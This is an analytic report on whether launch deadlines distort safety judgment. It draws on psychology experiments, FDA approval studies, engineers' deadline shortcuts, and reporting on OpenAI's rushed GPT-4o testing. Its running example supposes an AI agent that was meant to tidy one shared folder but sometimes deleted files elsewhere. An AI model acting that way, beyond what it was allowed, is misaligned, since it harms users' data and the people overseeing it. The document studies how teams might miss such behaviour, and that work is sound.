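These exceptions limit how much a developer can leave until after launch. To know whether one applies, the developer must find out before launch whether the model could cause irreversible harm. That may require slow expert study, which a tight schedule leaves little time for.

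## Does pressure change how people see a risk or only what they choose?

In the earlier example, the managers Ana and Ben both approved a launch, Ana because she underestimated the danger and Ben because he accepted it. After the Columbia accident, investigators could not tell whether the launch date had affected NASA's managers in either way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by putting only some people under pressure, then comparing how the two groups judge the risk and what they choose.

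Their results suggest that pressure can change both how people see a risk and what they choose. The better evidence for a change in perception comes from people who had committed to a goal but were in no hurry. The evidence on hurry alone is more limited, and it doesn't always imply that people see less danger.

### Hurried students and a man in a doorway

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested how hurry affects people who come across someone in trouble. Forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary each prepared a short talk, then walked to the next building to record it. Some of the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed by. The others were about jobs for seminary graduates.

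As each student left, an assistant said that the people next door had expected the student a few minutes ago, were ready for the student, or needed a few more minutes. On the way, the student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the researchers and did not know how much of a hurry each student was in. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages.

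| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| There are a few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| They are ready for you | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| You are late | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The effect of hurry was statistically significant, although the comparison between the most and least hurried students rests on only 18 people. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Several of them stepped over the man on their way to give the talk, so thinking about the right values just beforehand evidently did not guarantee that students would act on them.

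Darley and Batson were unsure whether the hurried students had failed to notice that the man might need help or had noticed and kept going. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned him as someone who might have needed help, but some said they had not realized this as they walked past. Others seemed anxious when they arrived, as if they had decided not to stop. The students were hurrying because an experimenter was depending on them, so "conflict, rather than callousness" might explain why they did not stop.

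The published scores roughly show how many students reacted in each way. A student scored 0 for not noticing that the man might need help, 1 for noticing but not helping, and 2 to 5 for various kinds of help. The ten hurried students averaged 0.7, or 7 points in total. The one who helped scored at least 2, so the other nine had at most 5 points between them, and at least four of them scored 0. The separate averages for the two speech topics imply that at least three of the nine scored 1.

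This split is uncertain because the researchers relied partly on what students said later, and students who felt ashamed had a reason to claim they hadn't realized. Still, it suggests that the same pressure affected similar people in different ways. One hurried tester might read a log of deleted files without recognizing a safety problem, while another might recognize it but carry on because colleagues are waiting for the results. Unlike the viewers who missed the gorilla, the first tester would probably remember the log if asked about it.

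### Judging hazards against the clock

People tend to rate useful things as less risky, although something can be both useful and dangerous. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge both qualities from a general feeling about the thing, a shortcut called the affect heuristic. For example, someone who likes mobile phones will tend to think they are both useful and safe. The shortcut saves effort, which suggests that people rely on it more when they have little time.

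To test this, they had 54 psychology students in Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants, on seven-point scales. Of these students, 28 had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock on the screen. The other 26 had no time limit.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that the student generally rated more beneficial things as less risky. The average was −0.45 with the clock and −0.33 without it, leaving out cigarettes and solar power, which had extreme ratings.

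The difference is in the predicted direction but might be due to chance. It narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and the more usual two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.11. A second analysis compared students' ratings of the same item and found a stronger link under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it. The time pressure was mild, since students took about 4.4 seconds per rating with it and about 5.5 without it. Tighter limits might have a larger effect.

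Even if the effect is real, time pressure changed how closely the two ratings went together rather than making everything look safer. Risk scores barely moved for cigarettes (6.2 under time pressure and 6.3 without it) or solar power (1.7 and 1.6). If people rely more on their feelings when they hurry, things they like should look safer and things they dislike should look more dangerous. A team proud of its new model might then underestimate the danger, while a team that distrusts the model might become more cautious than the evidence requires.

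There is much stronger evidence that hearing about benefits lowers perceived risk, with or without a deadline. In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave more than 200 American students a short text about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. One text described only the good safety record of nuclear power. Its readers lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not mention any benefits.

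Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People who read only about a technology's benefits lowered their rating of its risk by about 0.6 points. Reading that the benefits were small did not make a technology seem riskier, so the result did not hold in every case. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect, since people might reason from benefits to risks. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment.

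A launch team constantly hears about benefits through sales forecasts, benchmark scores and messages from eager customers. If the laboratory result carries over, hearing about benefits will make the model look somewhat safer, even when the information has no bearing on safety. This would happen even when the launch is far off, though the team probably hears about benefits more often as the date approaches.

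### Optimism after a decision

Announcing a launch date could also shift a team from weighing whether to launch to planning how. Gollwitzer and Keller (2016), in *Mindset theory*, describe people at the first stage as open to arguments for and against what they want. Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller argued in *Deliberative and implemental mind-sets* (1990) that at the second stage, thinking further about the goal's value doesn't help people carry it out.

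The way of thinking at each stage carries over to unrelated tasks, so researchers can test its effects. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions*, asked some students to list the pros and cons of a decision they had not yet made, such as whether to break off a relationship. Others planned the steps towards something they had already decided to do, such as getting a good job. All the students then rated their own and an average student's chances of suffering misfortunes, including divorce and a drinking problem.

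The researchers subtracted each student's estimate of their own risk from their estimate of the average student's risk and added up the differences. A higher score means a student felt safer than other people. Keller and Gollwitzer later repeated the second study with 114 German high school pupils and a slightly different list of misfortunes.

| Experiment | Risks rated | Weighing a decision | Neither exercise | Planning |
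|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Gollwitzer, Study 1 (about 100 students) | Five of various kinds | 6.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| Taylor and Gollwitzer, Study 2 (about 100 students) | Four that people think they can control | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| Same study | Four that people think they cannot control | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Keller and Gollwitzer (114 pupils) | Four that people think they can control | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
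| Same study | Four that people think they cannot control | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

All the groups felt safer than average, and those who had been planning felt safest. In the original experiments, people who weighed a decision saw about as much risk as people who did neither exercise, which suggests that planning made people more optimistic rather than that deliberation made them more realistic. But the students who did neither exercise gave their ratings together in a classroom, so that comparison is less reliable. Keller and Gollwitzer tested all three groups the same way.

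The effect appeared only for risks that people think they can control, and it was less than half as large as in 1995. For those risks, the difference between planning and deliberating was statistically significant, but the test of all three groups together narrowly missed significance. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original experiments suggested.

If this bias extends to product launches, a team would most underestimate the dangers it expects to manage, perhaps by monitoring the model or switching it off. But the experiments measured how safe people felt compared with their peers, and a score can rise because someone thinks other people are at greater risk. A launch team with the same bias might believe its model was safer than a rival's without underestimating how many of its customers the model would harm.

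An earlier study, published by Neil Weinstein and Judith Lyon in 1999, seems to contradict these results. It found that people who had decided to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas, rated their own risk higher than undecided people did. Keller and Gollwitzer object that the study measured the risk the decision was about, not unrelated risks. Those who had decided to test had also committed themselves to a precaution. Announcing the date of a safety test instead of a launch date might similarly lead people in a company to see more risk.

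Keller and Gollwitzer also cite research in which people who were planning expected to reach their goals sooner than people who were deliberating did. A team committed to a date might therefore underestimate how long its safety tests will take. It would then feel less schedule pressure than it should, because that pressure depends on how much time people think a task needs.

### From feeling safe to taking risks

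To see whether planning also makes people take more risks, Keller and Gollwitzer had 75 students inflate 20 balloons on a computer. Each pump added five cents to a balloon's value, but a balloon that burst was worth nothing, and the students didn't know when that would happen. Counting only balloons that didn't burst, students who had planned a project averaged 46 pumps per balloon, while students who had weighed a decision averaged 38.

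But students who had done neither exercise also pumped 46 times. In this experiment the deliberators differed from the other groups, whereas in the experiment on optimism the planners did. This is hard to explain if planners take more risks simply because they see less danger. Keller and Gollwitzer suggest that the game, which is engaging and pays real money, encourages everyone to take risks unless they have just been deliberating. Different people took part in the two experiments, so nobody can check whether those who felt safest took the most risks.

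Taking more risks in this game was not necessarily a mistake. The average balloon could take 59 pumps, and to earn as much as possible, a player should aim for about that number. All three groups were too cautious, especially the deliberators.

Keller and Gollwitzer (2018), in *The influence of mindsets on risk perception and risk-taking behavior*, repeated the balloon game with 169 people and found almost the same gap, 45 pumps against 38. Of these people, 156 also played a card game with known odds. Planners turned over 11.1 cards on average and deliberators 10.4, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size would require nearly 500 people in each of these two groups, so the study was too small to rule out an effect of planning.

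Planning may matter more when people have to guess the odds, as they did with the balloons. Testers of a new AI model usually have to guess too. Other gambling experiments had mixed results. In one, women took more risks when planning than when deliberating, but men took fewer. Another found no difference.

Research on changing people's behaviour also suggests that perceived risk has a limited effect on what they do. In 2014 Paschal Sheeran and colleagues pooled experiments that had raised people's perception of a risk. Perceived risk rose by 0.75 standard deviations, while risky behaviour fell by 0.25, a third as much. If the same ratio applied to planning, the difference of 0.44 standard deviations in the pupils' optimism would change risk taking by about 0.15. The differences in risk taking in the two balloon experiments were larger, at 0.58 and 0.44. The comparison is rough because the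 risks were different, but it suggests that planning affects choices in some way besides changing how dangerous things look. It may also make people more willing to accept a danger they see.

### Reconsidering a decision already made

A company worried about its team's optimism could ask the team to reconsider the arguments for and against launching. Taylor and Gollwitzer studied something similar with 80 male students in Munich. One group thought about whether to do something they hadn't yet decided on. Two other groups thought about whether they had been right to choose a project they had already decided on. Only one of these two groups had started its projects. The students then wrote down what they had been thinking.

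| Stage | Positive consequences considered, per person | Negative consequences considered, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Decided but not started | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Decided and started | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Undecided students gave both sides about equal attention. Those who had started their projects thought of only one negative consequence for every seven people and spent much of the time thinking about other things, such as the lecture hall. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because the students picked their own projects and people tend to choose projects with few disadvantages. The experiment therefore can't separate bias from good choices.

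In *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) asked people to list the positive and negative consequences of pursuing a goal and of not pursuing it. In the first experiment, 58 students rated their commitment to a personal goal on a seven-point scale before and after making the list. Commitment fell from 5.7 to 5.2 among the undecided but rose from 6.1 to 6.6 among those who had already decided. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 118 students, with smaller changes on a nine-point scale.

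The students in the second experiment also estimated how likely each consequence was. Those who had decided rated the advantages of their goal 80% likely on average, compared with 64% among the undecided. The two groups rated the disadvantages almost equally likely, at 66% and 65%. People who had made up their minds therefore had more faith in the advantages but were no less aware of the disadvantages, at least when the exercise made them list some.

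This result fits a change in what people accept better than a change in the danger they see. It also differs from the optimism experiments, in which people who had been planning rated their own risks as lower. The disadvantages in this experiment were consequences of the goal, such as the cost of changing one's degree course, and few were comparable to an accident. The students had chosen their own goals, so the advantages may have been more likely for those who had decided, but that doesn't easily explain why their commitment grew during the exercise.

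Similarly, a team that holds a safety review after the company has announced the launch date could discuss the risks sincerely and come away more determined to launch. The same discussion before the announcement might make the team more hesitant. But these experiments involved individuals thinking about their own lives, and a safety review also includes test results that can surprise people.

Keller and Gollwitzer describe experiments by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people changed their estimates of their own risks more after good news than after bad news. They remembered both kinds of news equally well, and the bias was much weaker when they estimated how common a risk was in general. A tester might similarly accept that AI agents often delete the wrong files but not believe that the company's own agent does. Keller and Gollwitzer expect the bias to be stronger in people who are planning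 than in people who are still deliberating, but they did not test this.

### From a fixed date to "adequate"

Together, these experiments suggest how a team could come to believe that inadequate safety work is adequate. The steps below use the earlier example of the agent that was supposed to tidy one shared folder but sometimes deleted files elsewhere. A step is marked "well supported" if large experiments have reproduced the effect behind it, "weakly supported" if the evidence is small, mixed or indirect, and "untested" if none of the experiments above examined it.

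1. The company announces a launch date, and the team stops asking whether to release the agent and starts planning how. *Weakly supported.* Individuals think this way about projects they have chosen, but a launch team often works to a date that someone else chose.

2. Training finishes late, so the testers have to hurry. One of them sees the deletions in a log but doesn't stop to consider whether they matter. *Weakly supported.* Hurry made the seminary students less likely to help, but only some of them seem to have missed the man's need.

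3. A second tester does consider the deletions. This tester has heard for weeks how useful the agent will be, and so the deletions look less dangerous. *Well supported*, although the effect is modest and the experiments asked the public about familiar technologies.

4. With little time to study the log, the second tester relies more on a general impression of the agent, which is favourable. *Weakly supported.* The only evidence above is the experiment with 54 students, and a tester who disliked the agent might become more worried instead.

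5. The second tester blames a faulty test environment and doesn't rerun the test. *Weakly supported.* People do give less weight to bad news about themselves, but those experiments involved neither deadlines nor test results.

6. The team meets to weigh up the risks and benefits, pays most attention to the reasons for launching and leaves more committed to the date. *Weakly supported.* The effect appeared in students' decisions about their own goals, not in group decisions about a product.

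7. Everyone agrees that the safety work is adequate and would say the same in private. *Untested.* None of the experiments asked people whether a set of tests was sufficient, or compared what they said in private with what they signed.

A team could reach the last step without going through all the others. If nobody understands what the log shows, nobody has to explain it away. Someone who does understand it might report the problem at any point before the launch. The full sequence may therefore be unlikely for any one anomaly but still matter in a review that finds many.

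If an anomaly has to get past four people or stages, and each has a hypothetical 60% chance of letting it through, its chance of getting past all four is 0.6^4, or about 13%. If a review turns up ten such anomalies, all independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.87^10, or about 75%. In practice the chances would be linked, because people on the same team share the same deadline and hopes for the product.

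At several of these steps, a person who understood the danger could behave the same way as someone who didn't. The first tester might recognize the problem and say nothing because colleagues are waiting, as some of the seminary students apparently did. In the final meeting, some people might see the risks as clearly as before but, like the students who had already decided on their goals, expect more from the launch. They would approve the release alongside colleagues who thought it was safe.

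## Do safety decisions made close to a deadline turn out worse?

New medicines, unlike most products, have good records of when people made safety decisions and how much harm followed, so it is possible to check whether a rushed decision was a bad one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each new drug against a deadline, and doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected harm for years afterwards. The FDA has faced hundreds of these deadlines, whereas NASA had one launch date to meet before the Columbia accident. Researchers can therefore compare drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

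### Approvals bunch before the deadline

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it wanted to review a new drug. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies pay fees that fund the reviews, and the FDA aims to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For other drugs it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

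A penalty of this kind gives reviewers a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry once the drug is late. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for this pattern in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using the review times of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the law was in force, approvals of priority drugs bunched in the sixth month. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the limit was twelve months. After the limit changed in 1997, they bunched in the tenth month instead. There is no obvious reason the drugs themselves would have become ready two months sooner, so the deadline almost certainly caused the bunching.

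### More warnings after last-minute approvals

Carpenter and colleagues then examined what happened to 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with those it approved earlier or later. The ranges in the table follow from their published standard errors.

| Event after approval | Last-minute approvals compared with others | 95% range |
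|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 2% of the other drugs are later withdrawn, their odds of withdrawal are about 0.02. Multiplying by 6.9 gives odds of 0.14 for last-minute approvals, or a probability of about 12%. Using the ends of the range instead of 6.9, the probability could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. Because withdrawals are so rare, data on 337 drugs can show that last-minute approvals did worse, but very little about how much worse.

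The last row is the weakest evidence of danger, because companies often drop a tablet size or an injectable version that sells badly. It is also the only row whose difference could easily be due to chance.

### Hard cases or hurried reviews?

Last-minute approvals could turn out worse even if the deadline didn't impair anyone's judgment, because reviewers can approve straightforward drugs early but need until the deadline for difficult ones.

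In a hypothetical group of 100 drugs, 50 are straightforward, each with a 4% chance of causing serious problems later, and 50 are difficult, each with a 12% chance. Reviewers are equally careful with every drug, but they finish 40 of the straightforward ones and 10 of the difficult ones early, and leave the rest until the last two months. On average, 5.6% of the early approvals and 10.4% of the late ones will cause serious problems. The late rate is almost twice as high because more of the late approvals are difficult drugs.

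Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the company's experience and the year. They also ran a separate analysis on drugs matched by their characteristics. The results varied somewhat with the method, but last-minute approvals did not have significantly fewer problems in any version. These adjustments can't capture everything that makes a reviewer hesitate over a drug. But the comparison group included drugs that had missed their deadlines, which were probably some of the hardest cases. If difficulty alone explained the result, those drugs should have made the comparison group look worse.

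Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern in 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. According to Healio (2017), about 32% of these drugs had a safety event during a typical follow-up of nearly twelve years, and 23.6% were approved near a deadline. The abstract, reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, reports that drugs approved near a deadline had an estimated 1.9 times as many safety events as others, with a range of 1.2 to 3.1. This estimate is more precise than those for withdrawals and black-box warnings, partly because it includes milder events. Nearly half of the events were safety communications.

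The same analysis found fewer than half as many safety events after reviews of under 200 days. If a shortage of time were the main problem, the quickest reviews should have had the worst outcomes. Quick approvals probably went to drugs that were easier to evaluate, which suggests that difficulty affects timing and may also account for some of the excess safety events near deadlines.

A priority drug that the FDA approves just before its six-month deadline belongs to both groups. If the two ratios multiply, as they normally do in this kind of model, the drug would have about 0.87 times (1.9 × 0.46) as many events as a drug whose longer review ended well away from a deadline. So a short review that ends just before a deadline isn't necessarily worse than a longer one that doesn't.

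### The regulator's objections

This research began with a 2008 article by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems. Later that year three FDA officials, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the finding in the same journal.

In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues, including Nardinelli and Lanthier, used an internal FDA database to study 219 drugs that companies submitted after late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of these drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The researchers found no link between either event and the time window in which the FDA finished its review.

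This is real evidence against a large effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If about a quarter of the drugs were approved near a deadline, as in Downing's sample, we would expect about three of the 11 withdrawals to fall in that group by chance. If approval near a deadline doubled the risk, we would expect four or five, a difference too small to detect reliably. The boxed warnings are more informative, with about 12 of 30 expected in that group if the risk doubled and seven or eight if it didn't, but chance could still hide the difference. The study also left out drugs from the first years of the deadlines, which Carpenter and colleagues had included.

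Schick and colleagues conclude that the later problems may have been impossible to foresee from the information in the review. If so, approving those drugs was not a misjudgment, even if the reviewers were in a hurry, because the evidence they had supported approval. But the study tested only features that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in the trials, and found no link between these and later problems. An application can run to 100,000 pages, and a careful reader might still have found warning signs in it.

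The researchers did find that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to later receive a boxed warning. This doesn't necessarily mean that the shorter review caused mistakes. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, quotes the researchers' explanation that "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable" in drugs for more serious conditions. Regulators can knowingly accept more risk when they approve such a drug, and this can be sensible for patients with few other options.

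Researchers have also compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law, with conflicting results. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. In a later analysis of 748 drugs, described by BioPharma Dive, 21.2% of drugs from before the law received such a warning or left the market, compared with 26.7% of drugs from after it.

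Neither comparison isolates the effect of deadlines, because the law also paid for more reviewers. The staff of the FDA's drug centre more than doubled between 1981 and 2005. Deadlines could also do harm without noticeably changing the overall rate. If a quarter of approvals come near a deadline and have twice the usual risk, the rate for all drugs rises by only a quarter, which could easily go unnoticed among several decades of other changes.

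### The December rush

A better test would use a date unrelated to how long a drug has been under review, since difficult drugs wouldn't be expected to cluster just before it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) uses the end of the year. It covers about 3,300 US approvals, going back to 1980, and nearly 4,900 from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea.

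December had 15.1% of drug approvals in the United States and 21.1% in the other countries, compared with the 8.3% or so it would have if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In both groups, regulators approved roughly 50% more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in other periods of the month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while those elsewhere did not. In China, Japan and South Korea, approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year.

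No official rule explains this pattern. The time limits run from the day a company submits its application, so they fall throughout the year. The FDA reports its output for a year ending in September, which would produce a rush that month instead. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to clear their desks before a holiday or a new month. Regulators may approve drugs more readily than they reject them because the number of approvals is an obvious sign of productivity, while nobody can see the harm that a rejection prevented.

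A product team may behave similarly before a date that matters only by custom, such as the end of a quarter. Researchers who study only official launch dates would miss this pressure.

### Were the December drugs less safe?

Cohen and colleagues counted the adverse events reported for each drug in the United States and Europe, then compared drugs for the same disease from the same year. The table converts their estimates into approximate percentages.

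| Time of approval | Reports in the United States | Reports in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last ten days of a month | 24% more | 8% more |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

The estimates for December in the United States and for month-ends and Thanksgiving in Europe are narrowly short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The American estimate for Thanksgiving is significant but imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from about 40% to more than 300%.

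A popular drug generates more reports of adverse effects than a rarely used one, even if the popular drug is safer. In the American data, Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions and still found more reports for drugs approved in December.

The researchers also checked whether companies timed risky applications to arrive in the rush. They calculated when the FDA's review of each US application since 1998 was due to finish. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others, so the excess appeared only when the approval fell in December. Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or to act on the body in a new way. They also didn't spend unusually long under review, as they probably would have if regulators were saving difficult cases for the end of the year.

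Drugs approved in December also had about 10% more reports each when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher. This fits the idea that reviewers are less careful when they have more to finish.

These checks make it unlikely that difficult drugs explain the whole effect, but another test in the same paper casts doubt on the method. Lunar New Year is not a major holiday at the FDA, so American drugs approved in the week before it should be no more dangerous than others. Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in adverse events overall. However, drugs approved that week had about 67% more reports of deaths, compared with 24% more for December drugs. The results for serious adverse events in general were similar, and both Lunar New Year differences were statistically significant. Since the method found an effect where there should be none, it may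 also have exaggerated the effect of December.

The analysis also counts each drug once for every disease it treats, so a drug for five diseases appears five times with the same number of reports. Cohen and colleagues allowed for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but apparently not for these repeated entries. The estimates are therefore probably less certain than they look.

Their lowest estimate is that the December rush costs about 1,400 lives a year. The United States and Europe together approve about 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug from another month has about 1,200 reports. If December drugs have 20% more, the excess is

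77 × 1,200 × 0.20 ≈ 18,500 reports

About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives an estimate of about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raise the estimate to as many as 9,000. However, someone who reports a death only suspects that the drug caused it, and the calculation attributes the entire excess to rushed reviews. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The direction of the December effect is more believable than any particular number of deaths.

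### What the reviewers believed

Nobody in these studies asked the reviewers how dangerous they thought a drug was. The safety record would look the same whether a hurried reviewer missed a problem, explained it away, or accepted it to meet the deadline.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers knew they were rushing. In a 2003 survey by the government's Office of Inspector General, which Carpenter and colleagues describe, FDA staff said they had too little time to review and debate applications. They worried most about the end of the process, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. Inspectors were concerned that deadlines encouraged a "rush to finalize drug labels". But a reviewer can know that the process is rushed and still believe that the drug under review is safe.

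Rushed reviewers may make mistakes on the label, which is part of the approval and specifies the dose, the patients who should not take the drug and the medicines it should not be combined with. A reviewer could correctly decide that the drug is worth having but fail to notice that it is dangerous with a common heart medicine, and so never weigh that danger.

Outside experts might have raised safety concerns, but Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees less often for drugs under review deadlines than for drugs without them. The FDA also seemed to consult them less often for last-minute approvals than for others, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

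Reviewers have a reason to hurry even when they know the risk, because everyone can see immediately that a review is late, while harm from a drug can take years to appear. In Downing's sample, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The FDA could test whether a deadline changes how much risk reviewers perceive or only how much they accept by asking them to record a private estimate of each drug's risk well before the deadline and again on the day they sign.

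### Engineers who trust their colleagues

Design engineers are more like an AI team, because they work on their own company's product and rarely meet the people it might injure. In *Safety climate and increased risk* (2016), Daniels, Beesley and colleagues studied 165 engineers in 42 teams who were designing offshore oil and gas platforms or industrial plants such as medicine factories.

The engineers first rated their team's safety climate, meaning how far they thought the team and its leader put safety first. For example, they said whether the team strongly encouraged people to report unsafe features. Then, for two to four weeks spread over several months, a handheld computer questioned them four times a day. It asked whether they were working to a strict deadline and which of four shortcuts they had taken in the past hour:

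- assuming a value for missing data
- reusing an old design without updating it
- applying a solution that had worked before
- adding a feature that someone else would need to check

In 5,752 sets of answers, engineers reported about 50% more shortcuts when they were working to a deadline. Engineers who rated their team's safety climate about a point higher than their teammates did, on a five-point scale, reported roughly twice as many shortcuts with a deadline as without one. Those who rated it about a point lower than their teammates did reported only about 10% more.

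Engineers who trusted their team's commitment to safety took the most shortcuts under a deadline, but they seem to have taken the fewest without one. The second result is less certain because Daniels and colleagues tested how the effect of deadlines changed with safety climate, but did not separately test the effect of safety climate without a deadline.

Having a strict deadline seemed to matter more than how close it was. Engineers did not take significantly more shortcuts when the deadline was imminent than when it was further off. If AI teams are similar, a company can't solve the problem just by taking extra care in the final week.

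Daniels and colleagues suggest that engineers under a deadline do less safety work if they expect careful teammates to find any mistakes. This would explain why faith in the team makes deadlines more harmful, but the researchers didn't ask engineers what they expected of one another.

Many more faults could get through if checkers rely on one another. Suppose three people check a design in turn, and each would catch 80% of faults if they were the only checker. A fault then has a 0.2^3, or 0.8%, chance of getting past all three. If each relies on the other two and catches only half the faults, the chance rises to 0.5^3, or 12.5%. The design has still been checked three times, so each person might honestly describe the process as thorough.

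The same thing could happen in an AI safety review. Testers might skip a strange log because expert red teamers will look at the model next week. The red teamers might focus on other problems because the company will monitor the model after launch, while the people who run the monitoring assume that earlier reviewers dealt with anything serious. They all know that their own work has gaps but believe that the company's safety work as a whole is adequate. Because they are mistaken about what their colleagues have done, learning more about the model's dangers might not correct them unless they also learned what nobody had checked.

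A company's pride in its safety culture could therefore make its staff less careful under a deadline. In most research, a good safety climate is still associated with fewer accidents, but much of that evidence comes from people who could be hurt themselves or who work close to those who could.

The engineers' shortcuts were not necessarily mistakes, since a solution that worked before may be the safest choice. Nobody measured accidents, but Daniels and colleagues obtained the finished designs of 31 offshore teams, and an experienced safety engineer rated their complexity without knowing the teams' answers. More complex platforms can go wrong in more ways. Teams with a good safety climate produced simpler designs if they seldom worked to deadlines, and more complex ones if they often did. This supports the first result, but 31 teams is a small sample, and complexity is only an indirect sign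 of danger.

### Which evidence is closest to an AI release?

The table ranks the evidence by how closely it resembles an AI developer's decision to release a model. The ranking depends on who decides, what they decide and what happens if they are late.

| Rank | Evidence | Similarity to an AI release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drug approvals before an official deadline | Experts decide whether the public gets a new product, and pay a price for being late | The reviewers work for a regulator, not for the company that made the product |
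| 2 | Design engineers working to deadlines | A company's own staff make safety decisions about its product, and other people bear the danger | The engineers take many small decisions instead of approving a launch |
| 3 | Drug approvals before the end of a year or month, or a holiday | Experts approve a new product before a date that matters to them | There is no official penalty for waiting until January |
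| 4 | Drugs from before and after the 1992 law | The regulator has to work faster | The comparison covers whole periods, not individual decisions near a date |

These studies are not ordered by the quality of their evidence. The December study best guards against the possibility that difficult drugs explain the result, although Lunar New Year complicates its findings. The evidence from engineers offers the most insight into how a team might come to trust inadequate work, but the least insight into whether anyone gets hurt.

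An AI developer's leaders profit from a successful release, while FDA reviewers don't earn money from the drugs they approve, so a launch date might influence the leaders more than a deadline influences the reviewers. The leaders can also postpone a launch, as OpenAI did when it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, while the FDA can't change its deadlines as easily.

By the time the FDA starts its review, the company has usually spent years testing the drug on patients, so a shortage of time mainly affects how carefully reviewers read the results. But AI testers have to produce much of their evidence in the last weeks before launch, so a shortage of time can also leave them with fewer results to read.

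## Did AI teams that tested in a hurry believe their work was adequate?

The FDA's records show what happened after a drug was approved, but not what the reviewers believed when they approved it. Outsiders know less about the harm from AI releases but more about what the teams believed, because former employees have described how their teams worked, reporters have read internal emails, and developers have published accounts of their own mistakes. With this evidence, we can ask whether a hurried team missed a danger, explained it away, accepted it or hid it.

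Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI. This may only be because its staff have told reporters more, so it doesn't show that other developers are more careful.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

GPT-4o, which OpenAI's leaders scheduled to launch in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal, a member of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. The Post also reported that, before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party. Other outlets, including the Washington Examiner in *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024), repeated the story based on the Post's reporting.

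Three people told the Post anonymously that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the tests. One objected that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

The member of the preparedness team, also unnamed, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. Held also said OpenAI had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

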